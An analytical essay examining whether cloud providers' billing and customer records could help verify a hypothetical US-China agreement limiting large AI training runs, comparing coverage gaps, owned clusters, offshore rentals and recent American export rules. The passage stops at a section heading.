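# Unequal coverage of cloud-based checks on AI training in the United States and China

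## How cloud records could help check limits on AI training

Several researchers have proposed that governments could oversee advanced AI development by monitoring the computing power it uses. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or a further stage of one, from data. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Many AI developers rent those chips from a cloud provider, a company (private or state-owned) that rents computing capacity to outside customers. The provider has to record who used which chips and for how long, at least for billing. Two states that had agreed to limit AI training could use these records as one way to check each other's compliance.

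Cloud records exist only where one party rents computing power from another, so they miss companies, government bodies and armed forces that train on their own chips. This gap may be wider in one country than in another, which would matter a good deal to governments deciding whether to sign an agreement. The question is most pressing for the United States and China.

### A reference agreement

The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI training today. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a hypothetical one that would require them to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, meaning a set number of arithmetic operations. An undeclared run above the threshold would be a breach. Both countries would legally require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat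 would receive a narrow selection of those records and compare them with chip inventories. If it found discrepancies, it could request managed access, an inspection in which the host may shield secrets unrelated to the question.

Under this modest bargain, each side could keep training whatever it liked if it gave notice and accepted monitoring. Daley assumes that both governments would gain more from early warning than from concealment, but concedes that a government would have little reason to join if it expected a small lead to become a lasting one. He also thinks that most gains in assurance require exposing something valuable to the other side.

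Daley doesn't set a threshold, so this estimate uses 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparisons, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Chips in a big run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the estimate is based on 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so reaching 10²⁶ in that time would take about 32,000 chips.

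The number of chips needed depends on the assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the same run at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. It assumes 34% utilisation, which alone would raise the count to about 38,000. The rest of the difference implies a slower chip, with a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Fewer chips could also do the run in more time, so 16,000 H100s could finish it in 180 days. Other kinds of chip are commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. A developer whose chips ran at half the speed of an H100 would need 64,000 of them for the 90-day run.

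### A rented run, from contract to invoice

Suppose a developer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At the contract stage, the provider learns the customer's name, billing address and payment method, and usually a tax number. It also learns what hardware the customer wants, which is informative because few customers ask for tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network.

The provider meters the hours during the run. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed staff at six of them. They found that providers commonly also measure power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and that some log how busy each chip is. After the run, the provider bills the customer in chip-hours, which anyone can convert into operations, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer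 Scheme for Compute Providers*. The run in this example uses about 69 million H100-hours. An inspector who finds that figure on one customer's account knows that the customer had enough computing power to cross the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether the customer actually crossed the limit. Heim and colleagues treat the rented chips and hours as a total that the customer could use for one very large training run, several smaller ones, or running a finished model for its users. The invoice would look the same in each case. The record also omits the customer's code and training data, because providers design their services so that they cannot normally inspect either. An inspector can therefore learn from the record who rented the chips, how many and for how long, but not what model they were used for or why.

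Cloud providers could look for signs of AI training in records of chip use and network traffic. Large training runs tend to keep their chips evenly busy, send traffic between machines in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using measurements from a public set of more than 3,000 computing jobs. They doubt it would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. Customers could also disguise the pattern, though this would slow their training somewhat.

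A customer can also use cruder evasions, such as giving a false identity or renting through a front company. It can also split a run among several providers so that no single account reaches the threshold, much as money launderers break up a large deposit. Someone would have to combine the providers' records to detect the split.

The hours are the most reliable part of the record because the provider meters them and the customer has almost no way to alter the result. This is less reassuring between rival states than within one country, because a provider might falsify its own records, possibly on its government's instructions, and billing systems do not protect against that. Daley's agreement presumably calls for tamper-evident records for this reason.

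### Who owns the chips, and who rents them

Cloud providers create customer records when they rent out chips, whether they are state-owned or private. A state-owned telecom company that sells cloud services has customers, contracts and invoices, just as a private provider does. Google is a private company with a large cloud business, but when it trains a model on its own chips, it creates no customer record because there is no customer.

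An owned cluster is a group of linked AI chips that its owner uses, so it creates no customer records. An in-house cluster is an owned cluster that belongs to an AI developer or its parent company. Other owned clusters are state-run or military.

| Type of cluster | Example | Does an outsider rent the chips? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | A developer leases chips from a private or state-owned cloud provider | Yes | Customer record |
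| In-house | Google trains a model on its own chips | No | The company's internal logs |
| State-run | A government laboratory trains on a government cluster | No | The laboratory's internal logs |
| Military | An army trains on a cluster at its own base | No | Internal logs, probably secret |

The categories mainly describe how computing capacity is used, so a single site can fall into more than one. Google can rent out one hall of a data centre and train its own models in the next, and a government laboratory can sell its spare capacity to customers.

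Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover in-house clusters too, and argue that a technology company should not escape its duties by calling its usage internal. Egan and Heim had treated this as a possible extension that needed more research. A government could order companies to log their own training, but the logs would be weaker evidence than customer records because the same company would do the training and write the log, and no second party would have records to compare it with.

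### What customer records can and cannot establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer a useful way to see how much of the job customer records could do. In their scheme the organisations that own or use large clusters first declare what they own and what they have run on it. Under the reference agreement each state would pass the list of clusters on as its own declaration, a formal statement of the clusters on its territory or under its control. The authors then divide the checking into four subgoals:

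- **1.A:** the declared uses took place as described;
- **1.B:** the declared uses comply with the rules;
- **2.A:** the declared clusters had no large undeclared uses;
- **2.B:** there are no large undeclared clusters.

If all four hold, every large use of AI chips complies with the agreement.

Customer records help most with 2.A. Suppose a provider declares a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which can supply 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the invoices account for 140 million, the remaining 76 million are more than the 69 million needed for a run at the threshold. The chips may have stood idle, or the provider may have used them itself, but inspectors know to ask about the unbilled hours. Customer records can therefore help check even in-house training where a company rents out part of a cluster and uses the rest, as long as inspectors have a reliable count of the chips.

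For 1.A, the records can be used to check what developers declare. If a developer declares a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations but has paid for four times the chip-hours that such a run needs, it will have to explain the difference. The records help with 1.B only where the rule concerns the size of a run. They would not help check whether a developer had run required safety tests on the finished model or used banned training data.

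Cloud records do not help at all with 2.B, where a state leaves a cluster off its declaration. The state would be very unlikely to hand over records of who rented that cluster, and if the owner used the cluster itself instead of renting it out, there would be no such records. Inspectors would see the same complete and consistent invoices whether or not an undeclared cluster existed. More accurate billing data for the declared clusters would not show whether the declaration was complete.

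One such failure matters so much because, as Baker and colleagues explain, a state that means to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. The chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance of detecting it on that route. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching an undeclared run on a declared cluster and a 20% chance of finding an undeclared cluster (both figures are invented), the overall chance of detection would be close to 20%. Baker and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as when the easiest route to hide is also very expensive or when a state combines small violations of several kinds.

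According to the paper, six methods could each, once developed, support a whole system of checks. They rely on the chips themselves, on monitoring devices and on people, and customer records are not among them. Under the proposed scheme, cloud providers must make declarations and can help establish who is to blame for a violation. A provider is well placed to notice a violation on its own chips before any foreign inspector does. Suspicion falls on the customer if the provider reports it, and on both of them if the provider stays silent.

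### The American proposals of 2023 and 2024

The best-known plans for keeping such records were American and had little to do with treaties. Egan and Heim published their plan in October 2023, a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on renting because a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, which is impossible once chips have been exported. They instead proposed adapting the know-your-customer rules used in banking. Providers would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

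Executive Order 14110 adopted part of the idea that same month. It called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and for American developers to report their own large runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to run identification programmes for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues objected that this left out domestic customers, whose runs might be just as risky. The omission would be even more serious for the reference agreement, because the records China would want to see are those of American customers.

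The order also required any company that owned a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second to report the cluster's existence and location. That is the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, about three times what a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations requires. A company could therefore have trained a model at the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster too small to report.

Little of this lasted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the identification rule as a proposal. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce certain new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad export regulation from the last days of the Biden administration.

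Customer identification has since returned through export controls. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January allows certain chip exports to China on condition that, among other things, the recipient screens its remote users. In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went further with an interim rule on what BIS (2026) calls remote access through data centres in third countries. The rule targets offshore rental, in which customers rent chips located outside their own country. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives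 a delay of 90 days. Both rules are unilateral, so they provide Washington with information about Chinese customers without giving Beijing any about American ones.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026

US-China diplomacy on AI has moved faster in 2026 than in the two years before, after little earlier progress. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The last official dialogue was in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments formally set up the new dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical,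 except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

Both texts refer to exchanging views on risks and benefits, but neither passage mentions a compute threshold or a duty to declare training runs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that even for the incident channel, it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A jointly governed secretariat of the kind Daley describes would be hard to reconcile with that warning.

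Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the new American rule on remote access. They agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. The only specific commitment concerns military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both sides want a human involved in any major military decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

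## The view that cloud records would bind one side more than the other

If the United States and China each handed over their cloud providers' customer records, the exchange might look fair and still give inspectors a much better view of one country than the other. The objection runs as follows:

1. Leading American AI developers rent much of their computing power.
2. Chinese developers and government bodies can train on clusters they own.
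3. Customer records cover only rented computing power.
4. So if both countries accept the same duty to share customer records, inspectors will see more of America's training than of China's.

### Support for the premises

Different writers supply different parts of this argument. Heim and colleagues explain that developers often rent computing power because a large data centre costs a great deal up front and is cheaper to run at scale. They give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples. But they also point out that Google builds data centres for its own products, so the premise that American developers rent is true of only some of the leading ones.

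The evidence for Chinese ownership is less direct. Heim and colleagues list ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies with the world's largest data centres, so these companies at least have somewhere to train. For government bodies, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiled public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that nearly all the supercomputers among them were public projects or public-private partnerships. That finding covers 123 countries, however, and draws on little information about China. The premise is also only that Chinese developers *can* use their own clusters. Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that in practice Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia (*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling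 Cloud Compute*, 2026).

The third premise is true by the definition of a customer record. But a law could require similar records for in-house training, though Egan and Heim thought the US government would probably need new legal authority to extend their scheme that far. Other proposals don't depend on there being a customer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China track the chips themselves and verify their use.

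Unequal scrutiny matters because each government already worries that it will restrain itself while the other does not. Baker and colleagues quote an American warning about "ceding ground to China" through over-regulation, and a Chinese view that "[f]ailing to develop is the greatest threat to security". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western scholars (2026) argue that verification can make countries more confident that others are keeping shared commitments. Customer records would do this badly if they gave one side much more confidence than the other.

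Some people in Washington want terms that favour America. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours agreements that would limit Chinese AI development to some extent and put only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. If the objection is right, relying on cloud records would do something closer to the reverse, constraining American AI development more than Chinese.

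### Why average coverage misleads

Coverage is the share of a state's capacity for large training runs that a method of checking can observe. If a state has *C* chips in clusters of at least a few thousand, and customer records account for *R* of them, its coverage is *R* ÷ *C*.

This percentage is a poor guide to whether the state could cheat. A state planning a forbidden run would put it on a cluster that creates no customer records, so what matters is whether its largest unrecorded cluster can hold the run. If that cluster has *U* chips, the run takes

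*t* = *F* ÷ (*s* × *U*)

where *F* is the number of operations in the run and *s* is the number that each chip performs per second. The state can evade the records if *t* is no longer than it is willing to wait.

Suppose two states have 500,000 H100s each. Customer records cover 70% of State A's chips and 30% of State B's. A forbidden run takes 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Neither state will wait more than 180 days for the run to finish, because the model might be out of date by then. A state therefore needs an unrecorded cluster of about 16,000 chips. The table shows three ways the unrecorded chips might be arranged (all the figures are invented).

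| Scenario | State | Coverage | Unrecorded chips | Largest unrecorded cluster | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can evade | A | 70% | 150,000 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| | B | 30% | 350,000 | 120,000 | 24 days |
| Only B can evade | A | 70% | 150,000 | 5,000 | 579 days |
| | B | 30% | 350,000 | 120,000 | 24 days |
| Only A can evade | A | 70% | 150,000 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| | B | 30% | 350,000 | 5,000 | 579 days |

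Each state's coverage is the same in all three scenarios, but which states can evade the checks varies. Where both can, A's higher coverage gives B almost no protection, since A can still finish a secret training run in two months. Where only A can, A is the greater concern despite its higher coverage.

Two states that could both hide a small forbidden run might differ in whether they could hide a large one. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, would take 289 days on State A's cluster of 50,000 chips and 121 days on State B's cluster of 120,000.

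All this assumes that a run has to fit in one cluster. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs required chips in the same place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, to see whether verification would still work. If that assumption holds, the total number of unrecorded chips matters more than the size of the largest cluster. Thirty linked clusters of 5,000 chips each would finish the run of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days even if linking them wasted half their capacity. Both states could then evade the checks in every scenario in the table.

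The total number of chips in a country would also matter more. A country with two million chips and 90% coverage would have 200,000 unrecorded chips, while one with 250,000 chips and 30% coverage would have only 175,000.

The United States and China could probably both evade checks based on cloud customer records. Google trains on its own chips, so the United States very likely has clusters outside those records that are large enough for a training run at the threshold. Customer records alone would therefore probably not stop either country from cheating, whatever percentage of computing they covered in each.

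The objection still has some force, because the records would expose a good deal of lawful activity. State A would hand over information about 350,000 chips and State B about 150,000, so B would learn more about its rival's AI industry than A would. Neither could rule out a secret training run. The problem is therefore unequal exposure rather than unequal restraint, though a government might object to the exposure almost as much.

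### Developers could respond by buying their own chips

Coverage might fall once an agreement took effect. A developer that did not want inspectors to see its cloud rentals could buy chips instead, and cloud providers would then have no record of the developer's training.

People have sometimes moved away from whatever the authorities monitor. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. According to Egan and Heim, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting and more evasion by customers. They expected a similar response in computing, where American rules might send customers who valued privacy to countries with lighter rules. Tan similarly suggests that Chinese companies might start renting from data centres inside the United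 States if Washington restricted only their rentals from data centres abroad.

In both computing examples, the customer keeps renting. Buying is a bigger step, because the developer has to pay up front and loses the savings from a provider's scale. Long contracts would also slow the change. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

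Most developers would also gain little by leaving the cloud. Customer records contain no code or training data, so a developer that followed the rules would mainly reveal how much computing power it used. That information is commercially sensitive, but perhaps not enough to justify building a data centre. A developer planning a forbidden training run has far more to lose from the records. The few developers that left the cloud would therefore tend to be the ones inspectors most wanted to watch.

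Even a small fall in coverage could matter if it creates a large unrecorded cluster. Suppose that State A's unrecorded chips are all in clusters of 5,000, and one developer buys 40,000 of the chips it had been renting. Coverage falls only from 70% to 62%, but State A now has an unrecorded cluster that could complete the run in 72 days, compared with 579 days for a cluster of 5,000.

It is not clear that a shift to owned clusters would favour China. American developers can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy and so give them a reason to keep renting even if inspectors are watching. In the short run, the shift might therefore be larger in the United States. China's own chip industry could change that later. Tan reports that Beijing has required technology companies to use more domestic chips, and warns that American restrictions on cloud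 access could speed up Chinese chip production. Monitoring is milder than restriction, so it would presumably speed up production less.

The incentive to buy chips depends on the law treating owned chips differently from rented ones. If developers also had to report in-house training, buying hardware would not exempt them from reporting, but there would be no outside cloud provider to corroborate their reports.

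### Would a secret run come to light more easily in America?

If both countries have large unrecorded clusters, the claim that only China could cheat needs further support. One possible argument is that American institutions make a training run harder to hide. A listed American company has to account to auditors and shareholders for its spending on chips. Its employees can talk to journalists, and a court can order it to produce its internal logs. It can also challenge a government request in court.

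Chinese companies and newspapers have much less freedom to oppose the state. Heim and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and companies to help with intelligence work when directed. This would make it dangerous for an employee to report a training run the government wanted to hide. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowing among the methods that could support a system of checks, but say its effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are.

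There is also evidence that less information comes out of China. Richardson and colleagues say that some countries deliberately under-report their computing projects, especially supercomputers, and that the resulting gaps in the team's dataset are worst for China. In that dataset, Chinese companies operate 0% of AI-related investment by value. That can't be close to the truth, and the team thinks its figures for Chinese operators are too low. Some of the gap may also come from the search method, since the team began its search of each country with a standard English question to an AI search tool, which could easily miss documents in Chinese.

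American openness also has limits. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to obtain information about foreigners from American cloud providers. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the government ordered Microsoft to give it access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. Outsiders don't know whose accounts they were or what the government found. Commercial activity in the United States can be hard to see too. Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent advanced chips in third countries, including a *Wall Street Journal* report on a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of them in Indonesia. He thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips inside the United States, but says much less information is available about it.

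Beijing might also doubt that American companies are independent of Washington, or of one another. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks between states. Five years later it was helping to defend Ukrainian government networks against Russia. Heim and colleagues cite this as evidence that voluntary promises of neutrality may not last. They also see a problem when a cloud provider has close financial ties to an AI developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The provider and the developer both profit if the developer makes rapid progress, which gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. American developers may rent more computing power, but often from such partners, whose records need extra scrutiny.

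Chinese public sources can reveal more than this argument implies. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud service. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, this came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents, which a Chinese institution had published itself. Amazon presumably had billing records for the rental, but they had not come to public attention despite American openness.

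This is only one case, and the university may not have tried very hard to hide what it was doing. Renting the chips this way was also legal under American law, as Tan explains. A government that had ordered a forbidden run could keep the purchase out of public tenders. American institutions would probably still make a secret run riskier for a private company than it would be in China, but they offer much less assurance about a classified government project.

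This difference in openness would affect any US-China agreement, even one that didn't use cloud records. It may also be a reason to collect them. Where journalists and courts are unlikely to expose a violation, inspectors have a greater need for records that companies must hand over by law, as long as the government lets companies hand over the real ones.

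## The view that cloud records also reach Chinese training runs

Several leading Chinese AI companies rent chips outside China. Each rental leaves a customer record with a provider that Beijing does not control, so cloud records may reveal more about Chinese training than the previous argument implies.

Export controls are the main reason for these rentals. Chinese developers cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but until recently they could rent them abroad. If their largest training runs take place there, a foreign company records the hours they use. Beijing could order a provider in China to falsify its records, but it would have much more trouble making a provider in Japan do so. On this view, cloud records expose China more than the United States, because American developers have no similar reason to train in countries friendly to China, and Beijing would have to rely on records that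 American companies keep and Washington hands over.

Records of offshore rental would raise China's coverage but would not prevent cheating on their own. State B in the earlier example had 500,000 chips, and customer records covered 30% of them. Suppose its developers also rent 200,000 chips abroad and inspectors can see the records. Coverage rises to 50%, but State B still has an unrecorded cluster of 120,000 chips at home that could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 24 days. Offshore records would make cheating much harder only if export controls had left China without a large enough cluster of its own.

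### The known rentals

The reported deals mostly involve Blackwell chips, the generation Nvidia released after the H100. The B200, a common Blackwell chip, is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100. If it also runs at 40% of its peak speed, it performs 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 14,000 B200s. The times below assume that each customer uses all its chips for a single run.

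| Customer | Chips | Who would hold the customer record | Government with direct authority over the holder | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Nvidia chips, number not public | Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia | The host country, and the United States if the operator is American | Unknown |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | An Indonesian data centre | Indonesia | About 560 days |
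| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | A Japanese cloud provider | Japan | About 86 days |
| Moonshot AI | GB300s, number not public | A provider in Thailand, if Moonshot rented them | Thailand | Unknown |

INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up mentioned earlier, used its chips for financial and scientific AI. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt an existing frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That overstates the shortfall for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would need about six times as many chips to finish in 90 days, though it may be fair for the largest runs.

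Tencent's $1.2 billion deal is the best example for this view. The deal covers 15,000 chips, just enough for a 90-day training run at the threshold if a fast network connects them. But Tencent may need many of those chips to run finished models for its users.

Whether cloud records cover Alibaba's and ByteDance's training runs depends largely on who operates the data centres. Tan puts American cloud companies' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, so an American provider may hold some of the records. Other sites offer co-location, in which the data centre supplies space, power and cooling for customers' own servers. A Chinese company that put its servers there would have an owned cluster abroad. The data centre's operator could report how much electricity the company used, but would have no record of chip-hours.

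Tan also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. State bodies are therefore not limited to technology they own, although those with the most to hide probably don't use clouds abroad.

The reference agreement binds only the United States and China, so a provider in Japan, Indonesia or Thailand would have no duty to send its records to the secretariat. Beijing could order Chinese customers to hand over their own copies of the invoices, but that would again require trusting Beijing. The host countries would need to join the agreement, or at least let their providers report.

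### What the White House said about Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In a post on X on 22 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. According to Quartz (2026), he also said that Moonshot had obtained servers fitted with GB300s and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

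Kratsios named K3 when he wrote about distillation, but the sentence about Thailand refers only to Moonshot's "AI models" and includes the word "likely". It is therefore too strong to say that the White House traced K3's training to Thailand. Three sources told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell chips, which supports part of the statement but doesn't show where the chips were.

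It is also unclear whether Moonshot rented the chips in Thailand. In the wording Quartz quotes, acquiring servers and accessing chips in Thailand could be separate acts. Chiacu, reporting for Reuters, writes that Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. If that is right, Moonshot may have owned the servers and rented only the building that housed them, leaving no customer record of the chips' use.

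K3 may not even have crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of text. If K3 uses about 3% of its parameters at a time, as Moonshot's earlier K2 did, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the first training stage would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could do that in about three months. Both inputs are guesses, and later training stages would add to the total. But if they are roughly right, an agreement with that threshold would have missed one of China's leading models even if inspectors had seen every invoice.

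### What Washington can learn from Chinese customers

Renting computing power to Chinese companies could also help American intelligence agencies, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers the foreign customers of American cloud providers. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. The agencies might therefore learn about a Chinese developer's progress as well as how many chip-hours it uses. Tan suggests this may be one reason successive administrations left cloud access open for so long.

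Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries because they know the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside its own borders. This intelligence is probably least useful for customers with the most to hide, because they can choose a provider that isn't American. Tencent's provider is Japanese, so the US government could not get Tencent's records by demanding them from an American company. It would have to ask the Japanese government, spy on the provider, or make disclosure a condition of selling the provider chips.

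Tan leaves open whether the intelligence is worth the security risk of renting to China. Even if it is, the intelligence would help only one party to the reference agreement. An American agency that found signs of a forbidden run might not be able to tell the secretariat without revealing its methods. Beijing would have no similar way to check on OpenAI or Google, and could reasonably object to an agreement whose best evidence came from American intelligence.

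### What American rules now say about remote access

For years, American export law mostly did not cover cloud rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

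On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company will use them in another country. That requirement dates from November 2023, and the bureau was answering companies that had asked whether it still applied. The bureau let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they had. The guidance does not mention remote access. If it affected customer records at all, it probably increased them, because it made it harder for Chinese companies to own chips abroad but did not restrict renting.

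A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further by counting remote access to chips as an export, which would let the bureau regulate rentals inside the United States as well as abroad. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Tan reported in May 2026 that the House had passed a revised version. The Senate does not appear to have passed it since, and if it became law, the bureau would still have to write the regulations. In late June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

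The Bureau of Industry and Security then acted without a new law. Its interim rule of mid-November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant volume" of computing power. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Operators and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, and the bureau decides on licences case by case.

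The rule took effect on 19 November. The 90 days mentioned in some news accounts are a grace period for data centres that already had such customers. These data centres must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep those customers. The legality of the earlier rentals is now disputed. Tan called them perfectly legal in May, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments.

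The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. A cluster that size would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not come close to breaching the reference agreement, including INF Tech.

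Splitting a training run across small clusters rented from many data centres would probably not keep a developer under the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together data centres that are networked to share work, and such a run would probably link them in that way. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, may be easier to exploit. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, plausibly needs many chips for such systems, and an invoice would not show whether it had used some of them to train a language model.

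The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. Tan explains that the bureau has little power over chips in American data centres, because selling them to a company operating there is not an export. A Chinese developer could try to rent these chips, but its work would then run where the US government can monitor it most easily.

### Why Beijing could see the checks as aimed at its companies

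American officials already use information about who rents chips to restrict Chinese companies. In July, Schwartz reported in The Information that the Bureau of Industry and Security was formally investigating whether firms such as Moonshot were gaining access to advanced American chips. The November rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, and is aimed mainly at China, along with other countries under American arms embargoes. No Chinese rule requires a foreign data centre to seek Beijing's permission to serve an American developer.

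The Chinese government objected within a day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law to control what happens in other countries. The Commerce Ministry complained of interference in normal trade between Chinese companies and companies in third countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). DW reports that Beijing has also rejected the distillation accusations as baseless and called American threats of sanctions and model bans "technological bullying".

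None of these statements is about an agreement to limit training, but they suggest how Beijing might receive a proposal based on the same records. If a customer record showed the secretariat that Tencent was keeping within the threshold, it would also show Washington which Japanese company to pressure. Host governments would have reason to cooperate with Washington, whatever they had promised Beijing. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

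An agreement could forbid the parties to use its records for export enforcement, but China would have trouble confirming that a later American licence refusal had nothing to do with them. It might work better to keep the details from Washington by having providers report to the secretariat, which would tell the governments only when a customer's total came near the threshold. That would protect most commercial rentals, though Beijing would have to trust the secretariat's staff.

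### Whether the rentals will last

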